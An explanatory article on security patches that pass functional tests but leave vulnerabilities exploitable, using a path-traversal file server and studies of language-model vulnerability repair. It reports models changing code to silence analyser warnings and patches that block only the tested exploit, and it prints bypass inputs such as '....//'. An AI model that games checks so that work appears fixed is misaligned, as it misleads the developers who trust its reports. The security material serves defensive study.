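# Security patches that pass functional tests but leave the vulnerability exploitable

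## Functional tests, exploits and what counts as a fixed vulnerability

A security patch is a change to a program that is meant to close a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker read, alter or disable something they shouldn't be able to. Before accepting a patch, developers normally run the program's functional tests, which give it expected inputs and check that it does what its users want. A patch can pass all of these tests and still leave the vulnerability open, because an attacker sends inputs that ordinary users would not.

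Language models and coding agents now write many security fixes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warned in *VulnRepairEval* (2025) that without strict checks, these fixes can create a false sense of safety. Developers usually merge a fix because it passes the tests. Yu, Shi and colleagues note in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) that production codebases require, at a minimum, that new code pass all existing tests.

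### A function that serves files by name

Take a small Python function that returns files from one folder of a web server.

```python
import os

BASE = "/srv/app/public"

def serve(name):
    path = BASE + "/" + name
    if not os.path.isfile(path):
        return 404, ""
    return 200, open(path).read()
```

The function joins the folder's path to whatever name the visitor sends. It returns the file's contents with the status code 200, or the code 404 if no such file exists. Two functional tests come with it, one for a file that exists and one for a file that does not:

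```python
assert serve("hello.txt") == (200, "hello\n")
assert serve("missing.txt") == (404, "")
```

Both pass, but an attacker can send the name `../../../etc/passwd`. On most operating systems `..` means the parent folder, so each `../` moves up one level, from `public` to `app`, then to `srv`, then to the top of the disk. The rest of the name leads to `/etc/passwd`, the list of the machine's user accounts, and the function returns that file. Security engineers call this path traversal. *CWE-22*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a social network that keeps each user's profile in a file. The mistake is common. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025) searched the code-hosting site GitHub for a JavaScript file server much like this one and successfully attacked 1,756 projects that contained it.

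Suppose three programmers, or three language models, each try to repair the function. One changes nothing, or nothing that matters, such as a comment. Another adds a line at the top that deletes the climbing sequence:

```python
    name = name.replace("../", "")
```

The last one replaces the line that builds the path. The new code works out where the path really leads, and refuses the request if that place lies outside the folder:

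```python
    root = os.path.realpath(BASE)
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([root, path]) != root:
        return 404, ""
```

| Patch | Both functional tests | Attack with `../../../etc/passwd` | Attack with `....//....//....//etc/passwd` |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | pass | returns the password file | 404 |
| Delete `../` in one pass | pass | 404 | returns the password file |
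| Resolve the path, then check it | pass | 404 | 404 |

The functional tests give the same result for all of these patches. The plain attack, `../../../etc/passwd`, works against the unchanged function but not against the patch that deletes `../`, which reduces the string to the harmless `etc/passwd`. An attacker can get past the deletion by writing `....//` in place of each `../`. The patch removes the `../` formed by the third, fourth and fifth characters, and the remaining characters form a new `../`. Python's `replace` goes through the string only once, so the new sequence stays. In the table's last column, the doubled version fails against the unchanged function because no folder named `....` exists. A tester who tried only that input would wrongly conclude that the original code was safe.

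OpenMage, a community-maintained version of the Magento online-shop software, used the same one-pass deletion in its code for importing data files. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25525* (2026) lists `....//` among the inputs that bypass it. The attacker needed an administrator's account, which limited the damage. The developers replaced the filter with code that keeps only the file name from the requested path, according to the longer advisory reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-6VQF-6FHM-7RC6* (2026).

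Repeating the deletion until no `../` remains would stop the doubled dots, but Windows also accepts a backslash as a separator, and a list of forbidden strings misses any that its author forgot. Resolving the path first avoids this problem because the program then checks where the path leads, however it is written. In one of MITRE's examples, the program checks that the path begins with `/safe_dir/` and then deletes the file without resolving the path first, so the input `/safe_dir/../important.dat` makes it delete a file in the parent folder. MITRE also advises decoding the input before checking it, and never decoding it twice, because an attacker can encode the dots so that they appear only after the check.

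GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, part of a security tool's documentation, contains a subtler mistake. It recommends resolving the path and then checking that it starts with `/server/static/images`, with no slash at the end. A request for `../images_private/key.txt` passes this check because it resolves to `/server/static/images_private/key.txt`, which is in a neighbouring folder but starts with the same characters. The patch above uses `commonpath` because it compares whole folder names.

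### Exploits, scanners and other oracles

An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, such as a test suite, a scanner or a reviewer. The two functional tests form one oracle. The name `../../../etc/passwd` provides another because it is a proof-of-concept exploit (PoC), an input or script that triggers a particular vulnerability. Some papers call this a proof of vulnerability (PoV), but Wang and colleagues use PoV for a minimal trigger and expect a PoC to carry out an end-to-end attack. The name with the doubled dots is a PoC variant, a different input that triggers the same underlying flaw.

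An exploit test needs an unmistakable sign of success. Akhoundali and colleagues placed a file of random characters, `/flag.txt`, in the root directory of each isolated test environment and counted a program as vulnerable if a request returned those characters. Some requests used doubly encoded addresses and nested sequences.

A failed exploit is harder to interpret, because the test itself may be faulty. Web browsers and the command-line tool curl normally simplify an address before sending it, so a request for `/../../flag.txt` reaches the server as `/flag.txt` and does no harm. The earliest copy of the vulnerable snippet that Akhoundali and colleagues found dates from 2010. A developer commented in 2012 that it was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, but someone tested the code and replied that it was safe. Much the same exchange took place in 2018. The researchers suspect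 that the people who called the code safe had tested it with a browser or with curl's default settings. Wang and colleagues guard against this kind of error by running every PoC in two containers that differ only in the patch. The PoC must succeed against the unpatched program and fail against the patched one, so a PoC that never worked can't count as evidence of a repair.

Many vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs are memory errors, so testers often use a sanitizer, which is instrumentation that stops a running program and reports when it makes such an error. A sanitizer would not detect the file server's vulnerability, because reading the password file involves no memory error. Sanitizers work well with fuzzing, which runs a program on a large number of generated inputs to find some that make it fail. Fuzzing can find variants that testers did not think of.

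A static analyser looks for insecure patterns in source code without running it. According to MITRE, it usually models how data moves through the program, then searches for routes from a source, where input comes in, to a sink, where the input reaches something sensitive such as the file system. This method needs no exploit and scales to thousands of projects, but a match does not prove that the code is vulnerable. In the GitHub search, the analyser flagged 8,397 files. The researchers could start 4,489 of the programs automatically, and their exploits worked on 1,756 of those. Many of the other 2,733 were presumably false alarms, though some may have been vulnerable to an attack the researchers did not try.

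### When a vulnerability counts as fixed

A CVE is a numbered, published vulnerability, and a CWE is a numbered type of weakness. For example, CVE-2026-25525 is a vulnerability in OpenMage of type CWE-22, path traversal. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, one CWE can be the root cause of many CVEs in different products. In a single program, the root cause is the mistake in the code that makes the vulnerability possible, and it may be far from the line where the program crashes. In the file server, the root cause is that the function opens a path without checking where it leads, and deleting `../` doesn't correct that mistake.

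The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Read strictly, this means a patch fixes a vulnerability only if nobody can still exploit it. A PoC that stops working is much weaker evidence, since it rules out only one input. Nobody can try every input, so evaluations use weaker criteria. Yu and colleagues found that most recent repair tools count a patch as correct if the program passes its existing tests and the PoC no longer works. Wang and colleagues require the patch to apply and the original exploit to fail. A patch that removed the file-serving function would count as a success on that criterion alone.

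Developers were releasing incomplete security fixes well before language models wrote patches. In October 2021 the developers of the Apache web server released version 2.4.50 to close a path traversal flaw that attackers were already exploiting. MITRE's record of the flaw, *CVE-2021-41773*, classifies it as CWE-22 and notes that the fix was incomplete. Eissing (2021), in *CVE-2021-42013*, announced the remaining vulnerability under a second CVE number and rated it critical. Hamza, in *Two Incomplete Fixes for a Path Traversal Vulnerability in ONNX*, reports that a flaw in ONNX, a widely used format for exchanging machine-learning models, took three patches to close. The problem also extends beyond file paths. Wang and colleagues cite incomplete fixes in the Python packages PyYAML, Pillow and Django, one of which later let attackers run their own code.

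When a fix is incomplete, the CVE Program's rules let whoever assigns CVE IDs either treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability or keep using the original ID. A single flaw that survived its patch can therefore appear in the CVE list as two separate flaws.

### Four possible outcomes of a patch

A patch must close the vulnerability and keep the program working. It can do both, either one alone, or neither, which gives four outcomes. We can illustrate all four with the file server by adding two more patches, one that refuses any name containing `..` and one that refuses any name that does not begin with a letter.

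| | Legitimate requests work | Some legitimate requests fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Secure** | Resolve the path, then check it | Refuse any name that contains `..` |
| **Not secure** | Delete `../` in one pass | Refuse any name that does not begin with a letter |

All four patches in this table pass both functional tests and stop `../../../etc/passwd`. They would all meet the standard that Yu and colleagues describe, which uses the existing tests plus the original PoC, but only the patch that resolves the path fixes the vulnerability.

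The one-pass deletion is a still-exploitable patch because an oracle accepted it although an attacker can still trigger the vulnerability. Refusing every `..` produces a behaviour-breaking patch, which stops the exploit but changes what the program does on legitimate input. A visitor who asks for the valid name `draft..txt` now gets a 404. The rule about first letters has both failures. It rejects `2026-report.txt`, and if the folder has a subfolder called `docs`, the name `docs/../../../../etc/passwd` still reaches the password file. The two failures call for different evidence. Trying more exploits and variants of them exposes a remaining vulnerability, while a broken feature shows up only when someone tries legitimate inputs that the old tests left out.

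Akhoundali and colleagues chose refusing every `..` as the repair for their 1,756 projects and had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write it into each one. They chose it because the change is short enough for a maintainer to review at a glance, alters no other variable, and works on Windows, where an alternative they considered would have blocked harmless requests. They acknowledged that file names with two dots were a corner case and suggested a narrower rule for anyone concerned about them. However, their pipeline would not have detected that the patch blocked such files. To check that an application still worked, it confirmed that the program started in the same way as before, requested the site's front page and compared the status code with the one from before the patch. It then tried the exploits and used a static rule to confirm that the new check was in place.

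Whether a change counts as breakage can depend on facts outside the code. OpenMage's final fix reduces a request for `june/orders.csv` to `orders.csv`, which breaks nothing unless a shop keeps its import files in subfolders. Even the one-pass deletion changes the harmless request `docs/../hello.txt` to `docs/hello.txt`, though few visitors would send it.

In other cases, a specification determines whether a patch is correct. Yu and colleagues describe a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, '0')`, which mixes a number with a string, crashed the interpreter because a faulty type check sent some mixed calls to code meant for strings. PHP's developers corrected the check so that such calls went to the numeric code. An automated repair tool instead added a new check just before the crash point, which raised an error unless both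 arguments were strings. This stopped the crash, but PHP permits mixed arguments, and the call should have returned ten numbers, descending from 9.9 to 0.9. With the tool's patch, it returned an error message. The patch still passed PHP's existing tests because none of them covered the difference.

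## The first language-model repair experiments, judged by static analysers

The faulty patch for PHP's `range()` got through because nobody had written a test for mixed arguments. Researchers who first tried language models on security bugs expected gaps of this kind, so they also checked the patches with a security tool. In December 2021, Pearce and colleagues posted an early and very large experiment of this sort, *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*. They asked models to repair vulnerabilities zero-shot, without any training for the task.

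The models in this experiment could only continue text and could not compile or run what they wrote, so their success rates don't show how well current coding agents perform. But the faults of static analysers as judges of patches affect every study that still uses them that way.

The group had tried part of that method a few months earlier on GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. For *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs in which a naive completion could be insecure. Copilot's completions produced 1,689 programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable. The researchers checked them with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, which stores source code as a database and runs queries for insecure patterns. Where no query would work, they read the code themselves. They did not check whether an attacker could exploit the weaknesses or whether the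 programs worked, though the later repair experiment added functional tests.

### How a bug report became a prompt

The researchers had to write each repair request as an unfinished source file because the models could only complete text. One of their C programs multiplies two numbers and returns the result as a string. The faulty version set aside 16 bytes for a string that can need 318, so a long result would overwrite neighbouring memory. The prompt contained the start of the program, then a comment with CodeQL's warning, which included both lengths, and then the faulty function with every line commented out. The model then wrote a new function.

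This program belongs to the synthetic set, in which a language model wrote the bugs as well as the repairs. Pearce and colleagues had two versions of OpenAI's Codex, the model family behind Copilot, complete the C program and a Python program that removes an email address from a mailing list, starting from the opening of each. They kept the distinct completions that passed the functional tests but triggered a CodeQL warning, 95 in C and 22 in Python. The Python programs were open to SQL injection because they pasted the visitor's text straight into a database command, which let a visitor add commands of their own. The same two models then wrote 500 candidate repairs for each of the 117 programs.

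For the next set, the researchers wrote seven short programs of 14 to 49 lines, each with a weakness from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. One redirects visitors to addresses on `example.com` but also accepts `compromised-example.com`. They compared seven models on these programs: three versions of Codex, two of AI21's Jurassic-1, the open-source PolyCoder, and a small model they had trained on C code. The historical set contained 12 published vulnerabilities in open-source projects.

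A candidate patch succeeded only if it passed both a functional check and a security check. For the synthetic and hand-written bugs, these were a set of functional tests and CodeQL. For the historical bugs, the researchers ran each project's own regression tests, which check that existing features still work, and then ran the patched program on the input known to crash the unpatched version, using a sanitizer to detect memory errors.

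### Working patches and secure patches

| Bugs | Candidates | Valid programs | Passed functional tests | Judged secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, C string | 47,500 | 22,034 | 20,029 | 1,014 | 491 |
| Synthetic, SQL injection | 11,000 | 10,796 | 7,594 | 5,077 | 3,197 |
| Seven hand-written programs | 10,000 | 6,393 | 4,021 | 4,452 | 2,796 |

CodeQL still found the vulnerability in 23,935 of the 27,623 synthetic repairs that passed the functional tests, or 87%. For the C string, the share was above 97%. The share was lower for the hand-written programs, where CodeQL flagged 30% of the repairs that passed.

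The opposite failure was also common. CodeQL judged 4,452 repairs of the hand-written programs secure, but 1,656 of these failed the functional tests. How often each failure occurred depended on the prompt. Three of the five prompt templates deleted the faulty function and gave at most a short comment naming the error. With these, 19% of the working repairs were still vulnerable, but 49% of the secure ones were broken. The other two templates kept the old function as a comment, and with these, 40% of the working repairs were vulnerable and 16% of the secure ones were broken. One hand-written program, which greets a visitor by name, shows why. Without the old code, a model had no way to know that the greeting belonged inside HTML paragraph tags, so it wrote a safe function that returned the wrong text. A model that saw the old code could keep the format, but it could also copy the flaw.

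Copying may explain an odd result from the synthetic set. When the models first wrote the Python program from its opening lines, 93.6% of their versions were free of the bug. When the prompt named the bug and showed the faulty code, only 29.6% of the valid repairs worked and were secure. Pearce and colleagues concluded that they needed to examine the contents of repair prompts more closely.

The historical bugs were harder to repair. Pearce and colleagues counted 982 of the models' 19,600 candidate patches, or 5%, as both working and secure, compared with 28% for the hand-written programs. The synthetic set's overall rate was only slightly higher than the historical one, at 6.3%, because just 1% of patches succeeded in the C string case, against 29% for SQL injection. The gap is clearer per bug, since at least one patch succeeded for both synthetic cases and all seven hand-written programs,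 but for only 8 of the 12 historical vulnerabilities. The historical patches were checked with a sanitizer and a crashing input instead of CodeQL, which could explain part of the difference because the two methods accept and reject different patches.

### When the same tool finds the bug and judges the repair

Pearce and colleagues conceded that regression tests are weak proxies for correctness. They cited GenProg, a repair tool from before language models, many of whose patches passed weak tests but were wrong. The sanitizer was similarly limited because it checked the program on only one crashing input. The figure of 982 is therefore closer to an upper limit on correct repairs than to a count of them.

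They also acknowledged that some of the repairs were checked with the same CodeQL queries that had found the bugs. In the synthetic set, a program counted as vulnerable only if CodeQL flagged it. The text of the warning then went into the prompt, and a repair counted as secure if the warning went away. But a warning can go away either because the flaw is gone or because the code now has a form that the query doesn't match, and the query gives the same result in both cases. An independent check would catch some of the flaws that remain, whereas the original query misses the same kinds of flaw in the repairs as it did in the original programs. The experiment can't reveal what those kinds are, because the set excluded every bug that CodeQL missed.

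For example, suppose an analyser's rule stops flagging the file server from the previous section once the server resolves a path and checks how it begins. A patch that checks for `/srv/app/public`, without a trailing slash, would remove the warning, but a visitor could still fetch `../public_old/key.txt` from the neighbouring folder.

This matters most when success is rare. CodeQL rejected 19,538 of the working C repairs and accepted 491. If it had missed only 2% of the insecure repairs, about 400 of the 491 it accepted would still be vulnerable. The real miss rate for this bug may well be close to zero, because the query compares the longest possible string with the space allocated for it, but few security flaws can be checked by comparing two numbers.

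In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) measured how much this circularity can inflate results. They tested methods that use an analyser's warnings to steer a model towards secure Python code. On RiskyPy, a benchmark built from tasks that tend to set off analysers, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. When they used a separate language model as the judge, after validating its verdicts against human labels, the security gain was significant in only 2 of the 12, so most of the apparent improvement was in avoiding warnings.

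### Vulnerabilities that analysers miss

A static analyser can miss most vulnerabilities even when it was not used to choose the bugs. In *SecurityEval Dataset*, Siddiq and Santos (2022) gave Copilot 130 Python prompts, each meant to invite one particular weakness. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 24 of the resulting programs (18.46%), and Bandit, an analyser for Python, found it in 14. The researchers found it in 96 (73.84%) when they read the code by hand. CodeQL therefore missed at least three-quarters of the insecure programs, even though 36 of the prompts came from examples in its own documentation.

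The manual count is also a judgement, since nobody tried to exploit these programs, but overcautious readers probably don't explain a gap this wide. The analysers did agree with the manual reading that Copilot's code was somewhat worse than that of InCoder, an open-source model, and Siddiq and Santos suggest that automatic scans could help with quick comparisons of this kind. But a tool that misses most of the flaws can't determine whether a particular patch is safe to merge.

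*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) reported far better figures for a Meta detector with 189 rules. The researchers labelled 50 model-written completions by hand in each of eight languages. The detector flagged 79% of the insecure completions (its recall), and 96% of its warnings were right (its precision). The researchers had used the same detector to find the insecure open-source code from which they built the test cases, so the tests favoured it by concentrating on weaknesses that its rules covered. Even with that advantage, it missed about a fifth of the insecure completions. The rules also detect risky coding practices rather than specific vulnerabilities, so a correct warning does not mean that an attack would work.

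Off-the-shelf tools did much worse on newer code. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared the results of CodeQL and Semgrep, another widely used analyser, with human labels on 1,080 code samples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A second reviewer independently checked 108 samples and agreed with the first almost every time.

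| Tool | Recall | Precision | Share of samples judged secure (human reviewers: 61%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | 80% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | 60% |

Semgrep's overall figure was very close to the human one, but only 65% of its individual verdicts matched the human verdicts. It missed nearly half of the vulnerable samples and raised about as many false alarms, so the errors cancelled out in the total. A study that reports only the percentage of secure programs would not show these errors.

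Static analysis rules are good at detecting dangerous code, such as a database command built by joining strings. They often miss weaknesses caused by a missing check, which *SPLASH* (2026) attributes to the lack of a suspicious pattern to match. For example, a page that never checks whether the visitor has permission to see it may contain no suspicious code. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on SecEvalPlus, a benchmark where many of the weaknesses have no such pattern. The tools flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that passed the functional tests but failed the security tests.

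### Warnings about code that nobody can exploit

Analysers also flag safe code. A rule may flag every database command that a program assembles from pieces, even when all the pieces are fixed text that no visitor can change. In Firouzi and Ghafari's comparison, about a third of CodeQL's warnings and half of Semgrep's were wrong. Even a correct warning may describe a weakness that no attacker can reach. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that only 11.8% were claimed to have detected at least one exploitable vulnerability.

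A false warning from a static analyser can cause a good patch to be rejected, so some of the repairs that Pearce and colleagues counted as vulnerable may have been fine. False warnings do more harm when a model changes the code to satisfy them. Lunghi and colleagues saw this in web applications that had to accept connections from other machines so that the tests could reach them. Semgrep has a rule against that setting, and the models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. This typically left a server that only its own machine could reach, so the functional tests and the exploits both failed. Counting successful attacks without checking the functional tests would have shown a security improvement.

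Pearce and colleagues were right to check each program for both function and security, which some later studies did not do. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) objected that evaluations often scored the two separately, so code that did nothing useful could still earn a high security score. It also showed a program open to command injection, in which an attacker's input reaches the operating system as a command. CodeQL missed the flaw with both its default and extended rules for that weakness.

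### From scanning code to attacking it

Several newer benchmarks run the program and attack it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) describes static scanning as the approach of the early benchmarks, such as SecurityEval and CyberSecEval. The study itself uses a benchmark in which a program fails only if it behaves insecurely when given an attack input.

Static analysers are still commonly used for evaluation. Firouzi and Ghafari listed nine papers on secure code generation from leading software-engineering venues in 2025. Eight used static analysers in their evaluation, and four of those eight involved no manual inspection. *The Language of Security* (2026) labels a snippet vulnerable if CodeQL detects at least one weakness.

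*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) also relies on CodeQL, but calls the result a proxy and checks it by hand. The researchers read 40 outputs and disagreed with CodeQL on three: one false alarm and two missed vulnerabilities. CodeQL did much worse on the GPT-4o samples, perhaps because 12 of the 41 rules used here were written for the benchmark's own scenarios. Few studies of new code have a more reliable check, because someone would first have to write an exploit for the generated program. Repairs of published vulnerabilities are easier to test, because an exploit for the original flaw may already be public.

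## Known vulnerabilities in Java, Python, Go and JavaScript, retested with exploits

Researchers who have a working exploit can attack a patched program instead of scanning its source code, then compare the result with that of the functional tests. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) did this with 319 patches that a language model wrote for 64 vulnerabilities in Java programs. Exploits still worked against 33 of the 112 patches that passed the functional tests (29%).

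Bui, Scandariato and Ferreyra (2022) collected these vulnerabilities from open-source projects for *Vul4J*. They examined 1,803 commits that fixed 912 vulnerabilities and kept the 79 that they could trigger with a test. Each entry includes the developers' fix and at least one exploit test. Some entries no longer run because they depend on outdated libraries, and Al-Maamari could reproduce 64.

The model received the vulnerable code and the name of the weakness, with instructions to fix it and preserve all functionality. It wrote five patches for each vulnerability, and Al-Maamari excluded one of the 320 patches after a timeout. The model is Gemini 2.0 Flash in the paper's introduction but Gemini 3.0 Flash in the description of the experiment, so it is unclear which version of Google's model produced the results.

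### Results for the Java patches

Al-Maamari compiled each patched program, ran the exploit test and then ran the project's full test suite. Forty-two patches did not compile. The other 277 divide as follows:

| | Passes the functional tests | Fails at least one functional test |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploit stopped** | 79 | 1 |
| **Exploit still works** | 33 | 164 |

Of Al-Maamari's 319 patches, 24.8% were fully correct, 51.4% failed both checks, and 10.3% worked but were insecure. But a team that merges whatever passes its tests would exclude the 42 patches that don't compile and the 165 that fail a test, and merge the remaining 112. Of those, 33 (29%) are still exploitable. This is a false discovery rate, the share of patches passing one oracle that fail a stricter one. The figure is rough because many of the 112 patches are repeated attempts at the same vulnerability.

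The success rate varied widely with the type of weakness. The model fixed infinite loops in 45% of its attempts but never fixed a vulnerability classed as improper input validation, although 95% of its patches for that type compiled. Al-Maamari's explanation is that a model can often work out from the code when a loop should stop, whereas valid input depends on what the application is for. The results for each of these two types are based on 40 patches for only eight vulnerabilities.

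Permission flaws produced the most misleading patches. Of 20 attempts, three were fully correct and seven passed the functional tests but remained exploitable. A team relying on its tests would therefore have accepted ten patches, seven of them insecure. The attempts cover just four vulnerabilities, so the exact proportion means little, but ordinary tests tend not to catch a missing permission check because they usually log in as someone who is allowed to do what the test does.

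### Whether the test suite contained the exploit

The table separates the exploit test from the functional tests, but in Vul4J the exploit test is often part of the project's own test suite. Bui et al. found most of their exploit tests by running each suite on the vulnerable and fixed versions and finding the tests whose results differed. They wrote their own only when they found none this way.

One entry, VUL4J-10, is a vulnerability in Apache Commons FileUpload, a library that handles uploaded files. An attacker can misdirect a file by hiding a null character in its path. In a demonstration by Bui and colleagues, two of the 69 tests in the full suite failed on the vulnerable version, including the exploit test. A patch that changed nothing would therefore fail this suite, and a researcher who treated it as a purely functional check would wrongly conclude that the patch had broken the program.

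Al-Maamari does not say whether the exploit tests stayed in the test suites. They can't have counted as functional tests for the 33 patches that failed only the exploit test. They may have counted for the 164 patches that failed both checks, and the scores suggest that many of these patches broke very little. The median patch passed 99.9% of its tests, and only 112 of the 319 passed all of them, so at least 47 of the 164 must have failed no more than about one test in a thousand.

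If the only test these 47 patches failed was the exploit, they belong with the 33 that worked but were insecure. The false discovery rate would then be 80 out of 159, or about half. In the table, only one of the 80 patches that stopped the exploit failed the suite, compared with 164 of the 197 that did not. A suite that included the exploit test would produce this kind of imbalance. Al-Maamari attributes it to the model's misunderstanding of the flaws, and classifies 143 of the 164 as wrong repair strategies that also changed the program's behaviour. Both explanations could be partly right.

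### Why the two average scores are hard to compare

Al-Maamari also gave every patch a security score and a functionality score, each between 0 and 1. The functionality score is the number of tests the patch passes divided by the number that the developers' fix passes. The security score is

S = P × (1 − min(W_after / max(W_before, 1), 1))

where P is 1 if the patch stops the exploit and 0 if it does not, and W is the number of warnings from the static analyser Semgrep before and after the patch. The average was 0.832 for functionality and 0.251 for security, and Al-Maamari concludes that models preserve functionality far better than they fix security.

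The two averages measure different things. The security average is the share of patches that stopped the exploit (80 of 319), and the Semgrep warnings did not affect it. The functionality average gives partial credit, and a patch can get most of it by leaving the program unchanged. The vulnerable version of FileUpload, for example, already passes 67 of its 69 tests, a score of 0.97. If both are scored as pass or fail, 35% of the patches passed every functional test and 25% stopped the exploit, a much smaller gap than the averages suggest.

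The scoring also makes near misses hard to detect. Al-Maamari averaged the two scores, so any patch that fails the exploit test gets at most 0.5. A patch that closed four of five routes to a vulnerability would get the same security score as one that closed none. Finding only one patch between 0.8 and 1 is therefore weaker evidence than the paper suggests that models either understand a vulnerability or don't, and that refining a failed patch is unlikely to help.

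### When stopping the exploit is the only requirement

Low success rates in repair benchmarks can have causes other than insecure patches that look correct. This is clearest in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, who started with 448 CVEs in Python projects and ended up with 23 for which they had working exploits. They gave 12 models the vulnerable source files with no description of the flaw. Each model had to find the flaw and write a patch in a strict line-by-line format, or reply that the code needed no change.

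The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, stopped the exploit in 5 of the 23 cases (21.7%), and the average was about 7%. Three of Gemini's five successes were nearly the same repair. The programs read YAML settings files with a function that can also run code hidden in the file, and Gemini replaced it with a safe function. The six reasoning models that Wang and colleagues examined more closely missed the vulnerability altogether in 57% to 78% of cases. Other attempts failed because the patch was too badly formatted to apply, which a developer would notice immediately.

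DeepSeek V3, an open-weight Chinese model, classified 20 of the 23 programs as needing no patch, and its patches for the other three all stopped the exploit. When Wang and colleagues ran it inside SWE-agent, software that lets a model explore and edit a project in several steps, it classified only six programs as safe and repaired six (26.1%), the best result in the study. They noticed that it tended to filter dangerous input rather than correct the program's logic. The filters stopped the exploits but may have left the root cause in place.

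Some of the six repairs could therefore have left the vulnerability exploitable, although Wang and colleagues reran exploits with altered payloads to reduce this risk. The filters may also have blocked legitimate input, which the study's success criterion would not have detected.

### Adding functional tests to the exploits

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PATCHEVAL*, required a patch to pass both functional tests and an exploit test. They assembled 1,000 CVEs in Go, JavaScript and Python from 2015 to 2025. In each official fix, security researchers separated the lines that closed the vulnerability from unrelated edits in the same commit. For 230 of the CVEs, the team also built a container to run the program and its exploit.

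The researchers found public exploit tests for 442 CVEs but could make only 192 of them work within two hours each. They wrote exploits from scratch for another 38 under the same limit. The 230 runnable cases are therefore the easiest to reproduce. Most of the security tests came from the developers' commits, and every security test had to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one. The researchers picked functional tests by hand, starting with those closest to the patched code.

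They tested ten standalone models and three agents that used Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving each the vulnerable functions and one attempt per CVE. The table shows the two best systems, the model whose patches broke the most, the one whose patches broke the fewest, and the total.

| System | Attempts | Stopped the exploit | Also passed the functional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 230 | 61 | 53 |
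| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 230 | 58 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 230 | 53 | 41 |
| OpenAI o3 | 230 | 42 | 40 |
| All 13 systems | 2,990 | 638 | 557 |

The best result was 53 of 230, or 23.0%. Across all 13 systems, 638 patches stopped the exploit, but 81 of them (13%) failed the functional tests. A study that ran only the exploits would have counted these behaviour-breaking patches as repairs. Wei and colleagues do not report how many patches passed the functional tests while the exploit still worked, so their results can't confirm or contradict the 29% from the Java patches.

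One of the broken patches, for CVE-2022-46146, shows how much a functional test can matter for security. The flaw is in a Go library that handles logins for the monitoring system Prometheus. Checking a password is slow, so the library stores earlier results in a cache. It labelled each result by joining the username, the stored password hash and the password the visitor typed, with nothing between them. An attacker could craft a username and password that produced a misleading label. The developers added a separator and an extra check that the user was valid.

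A model removed the typed password from the label instead. This stopped the exploit, but the label for a user called `alice` was then the same whatever password was typed. Once she had logged in correctly, the cache would let in anyone who entered her name with any password. An existing functional test caught the mistake because it logs in as `alice` with the right password, then tries a wrong one and checks that it is refused. The exploit test, written for the original attack, did not detect the easier attack that the patch had made possible.

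The systems succeeded less often when the official fix was larger, averaging 32.5% for fixes that changed one to five lines and 7.7% for those that changed more than 20. Al-Maamari found a similar but fairly weak pattern in Java. In one of Wei and colleagues' cases, CVE-2022-23536, the program had to check a key-file setting in both the general configuration and the settings for one service. All 13 systems left out the general check.

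### Improving a patch with test results

Al-Maamari's prediction that failed patches would be hard to improve did not hold in this benchmark. When Wei and colleagues returned the compiler errors and failed tests to Gemini 2.5 Pro and let it try again, its successes rose from 52 to 134 after ten rounds. SWE-agent's successes rose from 32 to 87 in a version of the task where it also had to find the vulnerable code.

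These gains are hard to interpret because the model was guided by the same exploit test used to judge its success, much as with CodeQL in the earlier repair experiments. A model that learns why an exploit still works may correct the root cause, or it may add a condition that blocks that exploit and little else. Distinguishing between these outcomes would have required a second exploit that the model never saw. Still, the functional tests rule out the crudest ways of passing the exploit test, such as deleting the vulnerable feature.

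### Judging a patch without running it

Exploits are hard to build, and 770 of the 1,000 CVEs had no exploit that ran. It is easier to compare a patch with the developers' fix, called the reference patch. Exact matching counts a patch as correct only if it is identical to the reference. CodeBLEU, a common similarity score, gives partial credit for code that resembles the reference.

Wei and colleagues argue that neither method reliably distinguishes secure patches from insecure ones, though they don't report an error rate for similarity scores. They are probably right, because in the file server, the insecure path check differs from a secure one only by a missing final slash, while the `commonpath` patch is equally secure but looks quite different.

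The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 to judge whether each candidate patch was a valid fix, given the patch, the reference and a description of the vulnerability. The models' judgments agreed with the test results 76% to 81% of the time. Wei and colleagues call these judges unreliable in the paper's introduction, but in an appendix they recommend them as a practical substitute when approximate results are enough.

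The agreement rate overstates how well the judges did. Most of the patches had failed the tests, so a judge that rejected every patch unread would have agreed with the tests 77% to 81% of the time. According to the reported counts, the judges approved 224 patches across the three models whose patches they assessed. Only 105 of those had passed the tests, so by that standard more than half of the approvals were mistakes.

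The judges made some simple mistakes. GPT-4.1 or Gemini approved a patch for the dashboard software Grafana because it replaced a hand-assembled connection string with a safer structure, but the patch would not compile because it called functions from a package that the file did not import. The judges also rejected some correct patches that were written differently from the reference.

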